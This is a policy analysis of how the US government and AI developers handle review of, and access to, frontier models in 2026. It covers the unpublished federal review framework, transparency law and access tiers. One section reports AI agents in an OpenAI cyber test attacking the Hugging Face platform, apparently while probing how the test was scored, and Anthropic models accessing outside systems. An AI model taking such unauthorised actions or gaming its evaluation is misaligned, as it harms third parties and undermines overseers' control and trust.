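Sacks's own account makes it hard to call all this voluntary. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, Anthropic refused, and the government forced the model offline. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later. It may have agreed with the request, but it had good reason to comply even if it didn't. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June. Whether the term describes a lasting system is less certain, because both restrictions ended within three weeks, and by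 mid-July Sacks was warning that too much bureaucracy could make the United States lose its lead in AI.

Many of the critics don't object to the government having such a power. Brad Carson, who heads a political committee that supports AI safety, told Gold that recalling a dangerous model can be appropriate if the process is transparent and fair. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days before the directive that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

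War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create a narrow emergency power that requires written findings, strict time limits, a proportionate response and court review. Lutnick's letter of 12 June would have failed at least the first two conditions, because it gave no reasons and applied "until further notice".

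## The federal review framework that has not been published

The June order gave agencies 60 days to turn its voluntary review into a working process. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline". According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House wouldn't describe the framework's contents or say who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The next day, Axios reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

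### Who wrote it and who saw it

The order assigned the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and directed them to involve AI developers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the drafters as an NSA-led group. The administration doesn't appear to have named any of the drafters.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the deadline, and Axios later reported that industry had sent back marked-up changes. Developers were now advising officials on how to review the developers' own models, whereas in April OpenAI had said that officials were advising it. Neither side has disclosed which changes the companies asked for or which ones they got.

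On 4 August, White House staff went through the completed text with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) names Google but not Microsoft, and cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Axios refers to "meetings", so different companies may have attended different sessions.

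Forlini also calls the text a "current draft" and says attendees suggested another event, perhaps to continue the discussion. The White House may have met its deadline with a document it still expected to change.

Officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document. By September, the companies were essentially relying on memory, according to Axios. Unless a company had kept the earlier draft, its lawyers had no text to check when they disagreed about a rule.

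Most developers of open-weight models missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia was a partial exception because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is a well-known advocate of open models.

Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefing won't submit their models to the voluntary process because they know too little about it. Officials also told the invited firms that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

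### What has leaked

Several people briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. One source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

OpenAI can probably manage without a published framework, because its newest models obviously qualify and it can ask the White House about doubtful cases. A company whose model is excellent at one task and ordinary at the rest is much worse off, because it can't tell whether that one strength is enough to qualify.

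The framework excludes open models and says nothing in it should restrict them after release, so it doesn't cover Kimi K3, the Chinese model that CAISI and UK AISI tested in July. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that a voluntary process was never the right tool for such models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

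The exclusion could help American developers of open models catch up, because they face fewer obstacles to release. But Nolan reports that some of them expect customers to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

The leaks describe high-security storage for models under review, detailed logs of who uses them, and reviewers from several parts of the administration. "Employees" would also have limited access, but the public accounts don't make clear whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, in which case a company might have to restrict work with its newest model for up to 30 days. The limit could instead apply to government employees, since the order directed agencies to guard against insiders misusing or leaking a model.

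Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Reviewers learn more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model. But by then the developer has probably planned a launch and promised early access to partners, so advice to put the model in a narrower access tier would come when it is hardest to follow.

Axios found in September that the final text has no process for reporting incidents to the public. Sources said companies still didn't know how to approach the government, or who would review or have access to their models. The names of the trusted partners haven't leaked.

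### Which models have gone through the review

GPT-6 Astra is the only one of the three big autumn models that its developer is known to have submitted for government review. Sam Altman said OpenAI had given it to the government and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He told Axios of the voluntary review, "we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. His remarks don't show what the reviewers found, how long they took, whether they asked for changes or whether the review affected who got Astra.

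There doesn't appear to be public confirmation that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon was reviewed under the framework. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to a smaller model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, but that was before agencies finished the framework. The lack of confirmation is little evidence either way, because neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose a review.

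A separate dispute with Britain suggests officials intend to review every such model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report, states that ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, saying the model was available only to certain American organisations. UK AISI did test Astra before its release, so the policy either allows exceptions or permits sharing once American testers have finished.

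If Fable 5.1 is a safeguarded version of Mythos 5.1, as Fable 5 was of Mythos 5, American officials may well have examined the underlying model. But Mint doesn't connect the policy to the framework, and an official's description of a policy isn't evidence that a particular review took place.

### The case for publication

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump in a letter to publish the framework. They included groups that seldom agree on regulation, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. The organisations asked for the standards, requirements, structure and details of how the process operates. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions for security or confidentiality.

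The signatories' main argument was that a government that sees a model first may also be able to restrict everyone else's access to it, so the public should know the rules the government follows. They also pointed out that Congress was writing its own AI legislation without knowing what the executive branch had already set up.

The letter's other argument was that secrecy favours the largest companies. This is plausible, but according to the leaks, the companies in the discussions are also the ones whose models the government will hold for up to 30 days, while many firms with weaker models will probably face no review. Big companies would benefit mainly if customers such as hospitals and banks began to treat a government review as a mark of quality. De Mooy expects the government to encourage this by letting companies say that their models completed the review. A small firm that can't find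 out how to enter the process couldn't compete for that mark.

De Mooy doesn't object to the review itself. She accepts that governments have long examined technologies with both civilian and military uses before release. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

| De Mooy's question | The standard she proposes | What is publicly known |
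|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of capability, clear enough for a developer to predict the answer before training ends | Closed, state-of-the-art and a security risk, without clear definitions |
| How long can a review last, and what happens then? | A maximum period, followed by release unless officials invoke a specific legal power | Up to 30 days; nothing about what follows |
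| Who decides on early access, and how? | Published criteria | No criteria or names |
| What can a developer do if it disagrees? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | No known appeal |
| What will the public be told, and when? | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction | No duty to disclose results or participation |

Her standard for the end of a review is the most demanding. If the reviewers run out of time, the developer may release the model before they have finished checking it. Developers can already do this in a voluntary process, so the rule is less risky than it sounds. The proposal would mainly stop officials from prolonging a review informally, which a company might fear after June. Officials could still block a model if they identified a law that allowed it.

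De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations are on the list approved for access, and describes the list as industrial policy without accountability. She argues that researchers and small firms will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

De Mooy also cites a report that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If it did, the instruction wasn't absolute, because the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out in July.

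*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the national security publication Lawfare, shows that the framework was still secret on 13 October. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to the text and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to the Mint report, ONCD had asked for a delay in such sharing, but it is not known whether the framework requires one.

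In an August article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner, its vice president for technology policy, argued that secrecy would let officials demand changes to a model's responses as a condition of release. There is no public evidence that they have done so. Publishing the permitted conditions wouldn't prevent such a demand, but a developer could point out that it wasn't one of them. Conner's article shouldn't count as further independent support for publication, because the Center also signed the September letter.

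No part of the official text appears to have come out by early December, although the evidence for the last few weeks is mostly an absence of reports. The White House did publicise its AI accord, a separate voluntary agreement on companies' internal controls. After meeting signatories on 3 December, it gave dates by which they should hire outside auditors and have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

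### The administration's reasons

The closest thing to an official explanation came on 3 August, when a White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified. The official was claiming a right to keep the framework private but gave no reason for doing so. The White House declined to comment to Axios the next day and didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. In September an official told Axios that the White House was still working with industry on implementation, which might explain a delay but not a decision never to publish.

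There are better arguments that officials could make:

- Details of where the government stores unreleased models, and how it guards them, would help anyone trying to steal one.
- A published threshold might show hostile states which abilities worry the NSA, or tempt a developer to keep its model just below the line.
- The technology changes quickly, and agencies can revise a private document without a public argument each time.

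The argument about storage is strong, but it applies only to the pages that describe storage. The worry about developers staying below the threshold is much weaker in a voluntary process, because a developer can avoid the review by declining to take part. Flexibility is useful to officials, but it also lets them treat two similar companies differently without anyone noticing.

### Classified tests with public rules

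De Mooy's alternative is to keep the tests secret but publish the criteria and procedure. She takes this idea from export controls. For decades, the government published thresholds for measures such as encryption key length and computer performance. Companies could check their products against these thresholds while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

The comparison works less well for hacking ability. An engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, but a developer may not know how well a model can hack until it has trained and tested it. A rule could instead set a threshold for training computation, which a developer knows in advance. California's SB 1047 used 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy calls such a figure a screen rather than a definition of risk. Better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a small amount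 of additional training can change what a model does while keeping it below the threshold.

Agencies could add a description of the abilities that concern them, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help. They could attach scores on public tests as examples, though developers can train a model to do well or badly on a known test. Developers would use the published criteria to judge when to ask for a review, and the results of the classified tests would determine whether the model was covered.

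The June order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so officials could publish the framework. They couldn't include the exact threshold without declassifying it, but they could name a contact office, set a deadline for replies, list the possible outcomes and explain how to appeal, none of which would help someone attack a network.

The procedure would be easy to publish, but the criteria would take some work. Companies would learn more from even imperfect criteria than from an undefined phrase they heard at a meeting.

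### Why open-government law reaches little of this

Three American laws that might seem to require more openness work differently when a company asks officials for advice, as OpenAI says it did in April, than when officials show companies a draft, as they did in the summer.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group to get advice. Such a group needs a charter and a balanced membership, and must normally announce its meetings and open them to the public. The public can generally also read papers prepared for the group, including drafts, although the government can withhold classified material and trade secrets.

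The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers advice that a group gives to the government, so it doesn't apply when OpenAI asks the NSA which companies should get a model. It might apply when officials ask companies to comment on a draft, but officials can avoid it by asking each company for its own opinion. Courts have also read the Act narrowly. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Act didn't cover a bar association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about possible judges.

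Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have commented on the framework separately, and the August meetings may only have been briefings. If the companies met as a fixed group and agreed on joint recommendations, a challenger would have a better argument. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a list of the meetings or a copy of the comments.

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release whatever parts it can reasonably separate from exempt material. The Act doesn't apply to companies' own files or to the president's closest advisers.

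A company that asks an agency for advice will usually send details of its model and release plans. FOIA exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure, including material a company normally keeps private and gives to the government on a promise of secrecy. The agency's written reply is harder to withhold on this ground because it comes from the government, but the agency can redact anything that reveals the company's plans. It can also withhold classified advice, and advice given by telephone may leave no record.

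The companies' marked-up comments on the draft might also count as confidential commercial information, but the framework itself probably wouldn't, because officials wrote it. The exemption for classified information covers the tests and the threshold, but the White House official's remark implies that at least some of the rest is unclassified. The exemption for internal discussion before a decision would be a weak reason to withhold a document that the White House calls complete and has already shown to outsiders.

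A requester therefore has a reasonable case for part of the framework. The Treasury or CISA would be a better place to ask than the NSA, if either kept a copy, because the NSA has its own statute protecting information about its activities. Getting the framework in time to be useful is difficult because agencies are supposed to decide within 20 working days but often take months, and a lawsuit can take years.

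The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, let anyone comment and explain its final choice before it imposes a binding rule. This process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, has exceptions for military and foreign affairs, internal procedure, statements of policy and cases where the agency has good cause to skip it.

Advice to one company about one release isn't a rule, so this law doesn't apply to it. The framework looks more like a rule because it covers many companies, but agencies can call it a statement of policy as long as participation is voluntary. The NSA's part might also fall under the military exception. A developer could argue that the agencies treat the framework as binding in practice, which courts do consider, but the developer would need proof that officials punished a company for staying out.

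Calling the review voluntary also helps the government because a voluntary review doesn't need a basis in statute. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system without one. When Commerce imposed a binding restriction on Anthropic in June, it used a letter under export-control law and published nothing about it in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

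| Law | A company asks officials for advice | Officials show companies a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Advisory Committee Act | Doesn't apply, because the company receives the advice | Applies only if the companies advise as a group |
| Freedom of Information Act | Covers the agency's records, but the company's plans are probably exempt | Covers unclassified parts of the draft held by an agency; companies' comments may be exempt |
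| Notice-and-comment rulemaking | Doesn't apply to advice to one company | Probably doesn't apply while the framework is voluntary |

These laws all allow the administration to be more open than they require. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, published two drafts of its voluntary AI risk framework in 2022 and took public comments before finishing it in January 2023. That framework covered no classified tests, but the agency could have run a similar process for the unclassified parts of the review framework.

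### A small developer tries to find out whether its model is covered

Suppose a company with 20 employees has trained a closed model to find flaws in the software that runs medical devices. The model is better than any other at this task but mediocre at everything else. The company was not invited to the White House in August, and it wants to release the model in January.

The company's lawyer starts with the June order, which is public. The order lets her ask whether the model is covered but doesn't specify which office she should write to. Companies that attended the meetings had the same problem in September.

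She then applies the leaked definition to the model. The model meets the requirement to be closed. Whether it counts as state-of-the-art depends on whether officials consider one narrow skill enough or look at general ability. A tool that finds flaws in hospital equipment could plausibly threaten national security, but so could many ordinary security products. The company can run public tests, but it cannot compare its scores with a classified threshold.

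She could write to the NSA and CAISI, but they might not reply. The order lets officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", so they may refuse. A FOIA request probably wouldn't produce the framework before January, and wouldn't produce the threshold at all.

If the NSA says the model is covered, the company must decide whether to volunteer. Thirty days without sales may be trivial for OpenAI but serious for a firm with one product. If the limits on "employees" apply to developers, the company's staff might also have to stop most of their work on the model during the review. The company can't properly assess these effects because it hasn't seen the terms.

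The review is voluntary, so the company can legally release the model if nobody replies. But Commerce might still send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. Having asked the NSA first might show good faith, though there is no public assurance that asking would protect the company.

A company can fairly reliably stay outside the framework by publishing its model's weights, because the leaked text leaves out open models. But attackers could then download the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently, which makes this the hardest kind of release to reverse.

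## What has been made public, and who can demand more

OpenAI and Anthropic have published far more about access than the government has about its framework. Anyone can read what each access tier allows and how the models performed in tests, but it is much harder to find out whose advice went into the tiers or to get a refusal reviewed.

### What the published documents cover

The developers publish five main kinds of document. A system card reports a new model's test results and safeguards. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out the protections a model needs at each level of capability. The others are programme pages, action plans and incident reports.

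The table covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's main 2026 documents. System cards are long, and the table may miss an acknowledgement in one of them that would change an entry.

| Document | Who advised on access | What they advised | What changed as a result | How to appeal a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | No known adviser on tiers; some name outside testers | At most, test findings | Sometimes a safeguard | Not covered |
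| Programme pages | Anthropic mentions the US government for its top tier; OpenAI names nobody | Not covered | Not covered | Retry or reapply; no appeal against a tier decision |
| Action plans | OpenAI cites unnamed experts | Not covered | No rule linked to any advice | Not covered |
| Safety frameworks | Nobody for a particular release | General rules only | General rules only | Not covered |
| Incident reports | Outside investigators, who looked at the incident and not at access | Findings about the incident | New security controls | Not covered |

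Programme pages are the most useful of these to an applicant. OpenAI lists the factors it weighs and warns that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access. But developers can rewrite these pages at any time. When Anthropic changed its programme on 6 October, it added a note saying that three tiers had replaced a single level of access. A November copy of OpenAI's troubleshooting page says "Updated: 2 days ago" but doesn't list the changes, so a reader would need an older copy to find them.

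The incident reports show that developers can disclose outside input when they want to. In August, OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face breach on the same day that two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published separate reports. Readers could see who had investigated and compare their conclusions with OpenAI's. A developer could disclose advice on access similarly, by naming the adviser, summarising the recommendation and saying whether it was followed.

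### What a refused applicant can do

OpenAI's terms for refused applicants have become slightly less strict. In July, a reply in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* told the applicant that the programme allowed neither retries nor appeals. OpenAI's help page had the same rule in August. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed that statement from the page and let applicants try again if the verification process offered another attempt, but it still hadn't added an appeal.

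OpenAI gives approved users more help than refused applicants. If Daybreak blocks a request that is clearly defensive, the user can send OpenAI the request's ID and a description of the task, which gives OpenAI a specific decision to look at. A refused applicant can report that the verification page crashed, but has no way to argue that OpenAI misjudged them.

The contract, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, adds no right of appeal. OpenAI can suspend a customer, demand more documents, or impose new conditions before letting the customer continue. Additional terms limit government users to defensive work for an approved mission. One of the few concessions to governments is that an agency doesn't have to cover OpenAI's costs if the law bars it from agreeing to do so.

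Applicants whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if they have stronger evidence. They keep any lower tier of access it has already approved. Anthropic also publishes a fairly detailed list of the evidence it accepts for Red Team Access, while OpenAI publishes no such list for its applicants. A small testing firm refused by Anthropic could see from the list that its client reference was more than a year old and get a new one.

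An applicant who reapplies to Anthropic starts again, and Anthropic doesn't promise to explain what was wrong the first time. This differs from an appeal, in which someone reconsiders the original decision, ideally someone who didn't make it.

Anthropic may offer a real appeal for identity checks. It says in its guidance on these checks that it can look at a person's records "to review an appeal". This could help someone whose passport failed a scan, but probably not a company that passed the identity check and didn't convince Anthropic that it needed the tier.

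Applicants for Specialized Access have the least certainty. Anthropic sets target review times for the two lower tiers but none for this one, which it reviews with the US government. It doesn't promise to tell refused applicants whether the objection came from officials, so they may not know whether to send better evidence to Anthropic or complain to an agency.

### How the Hugging Face breach changed the demands

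From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber test attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

No customer was involved. The agents were running inside OpenAI's own test, so better vetting of applicants wouldn't have prevented the attack.

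Before July, outside critics had mostly complained about who could use the strongest models and how the government chose those users. After the breach, they also asked what developers were doing with models that nobody outside could use yet. Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August with questions about federal oversight of unreleased models. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026) notes that several days passed before anyone identified OpenAI's model as responsible, and cites Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had accessed three other parties' systems.

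The federal review framework may not do much about this problem, because officials have encouraged companies to submit models close to release, and a model can attack someone during a much earlier test.

Journalists and private lawyers also began looking for internal records. In September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the breach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. The public learned of those emails through the newspaper rather than through a legally required disclosure by OpenAI.

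OpenAI also faces a class action in a California court over the breach. The plaintiffs claim that the attack violated the state's computer fraud law. If the case survives early challenges, they can require OpenAI to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. Those documents could reveal a great deal about OpenAI's testing, but probably little about access tiers, because tiers played no part in the attack.

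The breach brought much more scrutiny, but most of it concerned testing and internal security. A developer could meet nearly all of the resulting demands without naming anyone who advised it on access.

### Congress can ask, but a letter can't compel an answer

The most direct question about access came in a letter from five Democratic senators on 3 August. Kirsten Gillibrand led the letter, and Mark Warner, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff also signed it. The copy released through the US Senate (2026) is addressed to the secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce, the White House chief of staff, and the heads of OSTP and ONCD.

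The senators asked for the administration's "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Their request covers the decisions on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 more directly than the letter Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in September, in which a coalition asked for the framework's text.

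Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) calls the standards for judging a model's risk opaque. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called for clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House". The senators still supported government oversight. With the Hugging Face breach in mind, they wrote that "The Federal Government cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*.

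The senators asked for a response within 30 days, MeriTalk reported. The administration doesn't appear to have answered publicly. It didn't have to, because senators in the minority party normally can't issue a subpoena or call an official hearing without the majority's support.

Congressional committees have heard some testimony on the subject. The House held a hearing on AI security in June, and the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security answered questions about the Anthropic restrictions in July. In August the Center for American Progress asked Congress to hold hearings on those restrictions and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. No hearing seems to have focused on how the early customers were chosen or who advises developers about their access tiers.

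Several bills would require more disclosure:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act began as a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. De Mooy describes requirements for transparency, independent audits and security testing. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations of training computation.
- The Frontier Act would require strong internal risk management and evaluation by independent third parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
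- The AI Kill Switch Act is, like the Frontier Act, an early attempt to deal with the risks of frontier models and the government's power to restrict them, in the view of the Center for American Progress.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

None of these accounts mentions a duty to name outside advisers or to tell applicants why they were refused. An audit under the first two bills might cover access if the developer had presented its access tiers as a safeguard. The auditor would then check whether the developer followed its own rules, but not necessarily whether those rules were fair to a small hospital.

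The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review of any government restriction on a model, and possibly to give itself the power to overrule one. These rules would have been most useful in June, when Commerce would have had to disclose its restrictions on Anthropic and a court could have reviewed them. They would do less about a developer's own decisions, such as leaving an applicant in Daybreak Blue, which isn't a government restriction.

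In its June blueprint for federal oversight, OpenAI argued that choices about frontier AI should go through "democratic processes" and that the government has classified intelligence and other resources no company can match. The argument also applies to access tiers, but OpenAI doesn't need a new law to publish the advice it has already received.

The bills are unlikely to pass. President Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI safety, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus "elusive". Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

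### State laws cover safety plans, incidents and audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The Act requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish any restrictions that generally apply to the model's use. A large developer must also describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. Developers don't have to explain why they gave one bank access and refused another, or disclose what officials said about either. They can also redact material to protect trade secrets or national security.

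New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers safety plans and incidents, and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A wrongly refused application isn't a safety incident, so nobody would have to report it.

Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits. California laws signed in October set up a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This should make it harder for a developer to hire an auditor who lacks relevant skills.

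These state laws apply to access decisions only where a developer has made access part of its safety plan. OpenAI did something like this when it restricted GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical under its Preparedness Framework. An auditor could check whether OpenAI kept the restricted version from people it hadn't approved. That check wouldn't help a water utility that OpenAI had refused, because OpenAI could enforce the restriction perfectly and still have misjudged the utility.

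### The FTC and the European Commission can compel answers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The firm links the greater pressure on AI companies to the Hugging Face breach. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, so the breach may have added to the FTC's concerns without prompting the inquiry.

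The FTC could probably obtain records about access if they were relevant. If a developer told customers that it judged every applicant by the same factors but secretly let an existing partner block competitors, that might be deceptive, and the emails between the two would be evidence. Nothing public suggests that this has happened or that the FTC is looking for it.

Even if the FTC looked into the matter, the public might not see much. The agency normally keeps what companies give it confidential during an investigation, and often closes cases without publishing the evidence. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House's AI task force, which consults the AI industry, including some companies he is investigating.

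The European Commission has a more regular power under the EU's AI Act, which lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline. If the answers aren't enough, it can evaluate the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

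This power could extend to access tiers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, lists limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. If Anthropic relied on its tiers to show that it had reduced a model's risks, the Commission could ask how it chose the tiers and whether they worked. Anthropic's answers might reveal advice from governments or partner firms. The Commission could find it harder to ask about a model that Anthropic offers only to American organisations, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market.

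There appears to be no public case of the Commission using this power to examine a cyber access tier. If it did, it would have to protect trade secrets, so outsiders might learn only that it had accepted the company's explanation. The Commission would still have seen the evidence and been able to act on it. In the United States, five senators asked a similar question but had no power to require an answer.

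### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is one page long and voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. The signatories promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking systems.
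2. An internal team makes sure those controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports from the team and the auditor, and oversees repairs.

The first layer appears to be a response to the Hugging Face breach, and officials and the companies kept that focus at their meeting on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), they agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

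The auditors should start work a month before the standards are due, so they may at first have to rely on each company's own rules. The board committees have the same deadline as the standards, which leaves them almost no time to check whether anyone has complied. The first reviews will probably cover whether the team and auditor exist, though later ones could be more informative.

Auditors probably won't examine how a company assigns customers to tiers. The accord's controls concern what a model does, especially whether it breaks into systems it shouldn't. Cyber risk during use could include a criminal misusing a permissive model, so an auditor might check that a company's monitoring catches such a customer. The accord doesn't require auditors to examine whether the admission criteria are sensible, who suggested them or whether a refused applicant deserved a better answer, though a company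 could ask its auditor to do so.

The accord doesn't require the auditors' reports to be published either. They go to the board committee, which can demand repairs but has no duty to inform customers, Congress or the public. The announcement due by 31 December may be the only public result of this first stage. Readers should learn from it how each company intends to control its models, but not whether the controls work.

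Private reports can still be useful. An auditor may learn more if employees know their mistakes won't be made public, and a board can dismiss executives who ignore a warning. But the board represents the company's owners, while the main complaints about access come from outside it, including from competitors. Companies could publish a short summary of each audit without revealing any vulnerabilities.

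The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. The risk would be greater if the companies agreed on which customers should get their strongest models, since a defender refused by one could then be refused by all.

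The White House task force could still address access to cyber-capable models. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, so its report is due by about 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also commissioned a study from the president's science and technology advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is broad enough to include who controls access.

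Trump's announcement told the task force to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. Few of those groups are known to have taken part in the spring briefings or the August meetings on the framework. A small water utility could use this consultation to argue for published admission criteria and a real appeals process, but the task force can only recommend them. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to follow the recommendations unless the administration adopted them or Congress made them law.
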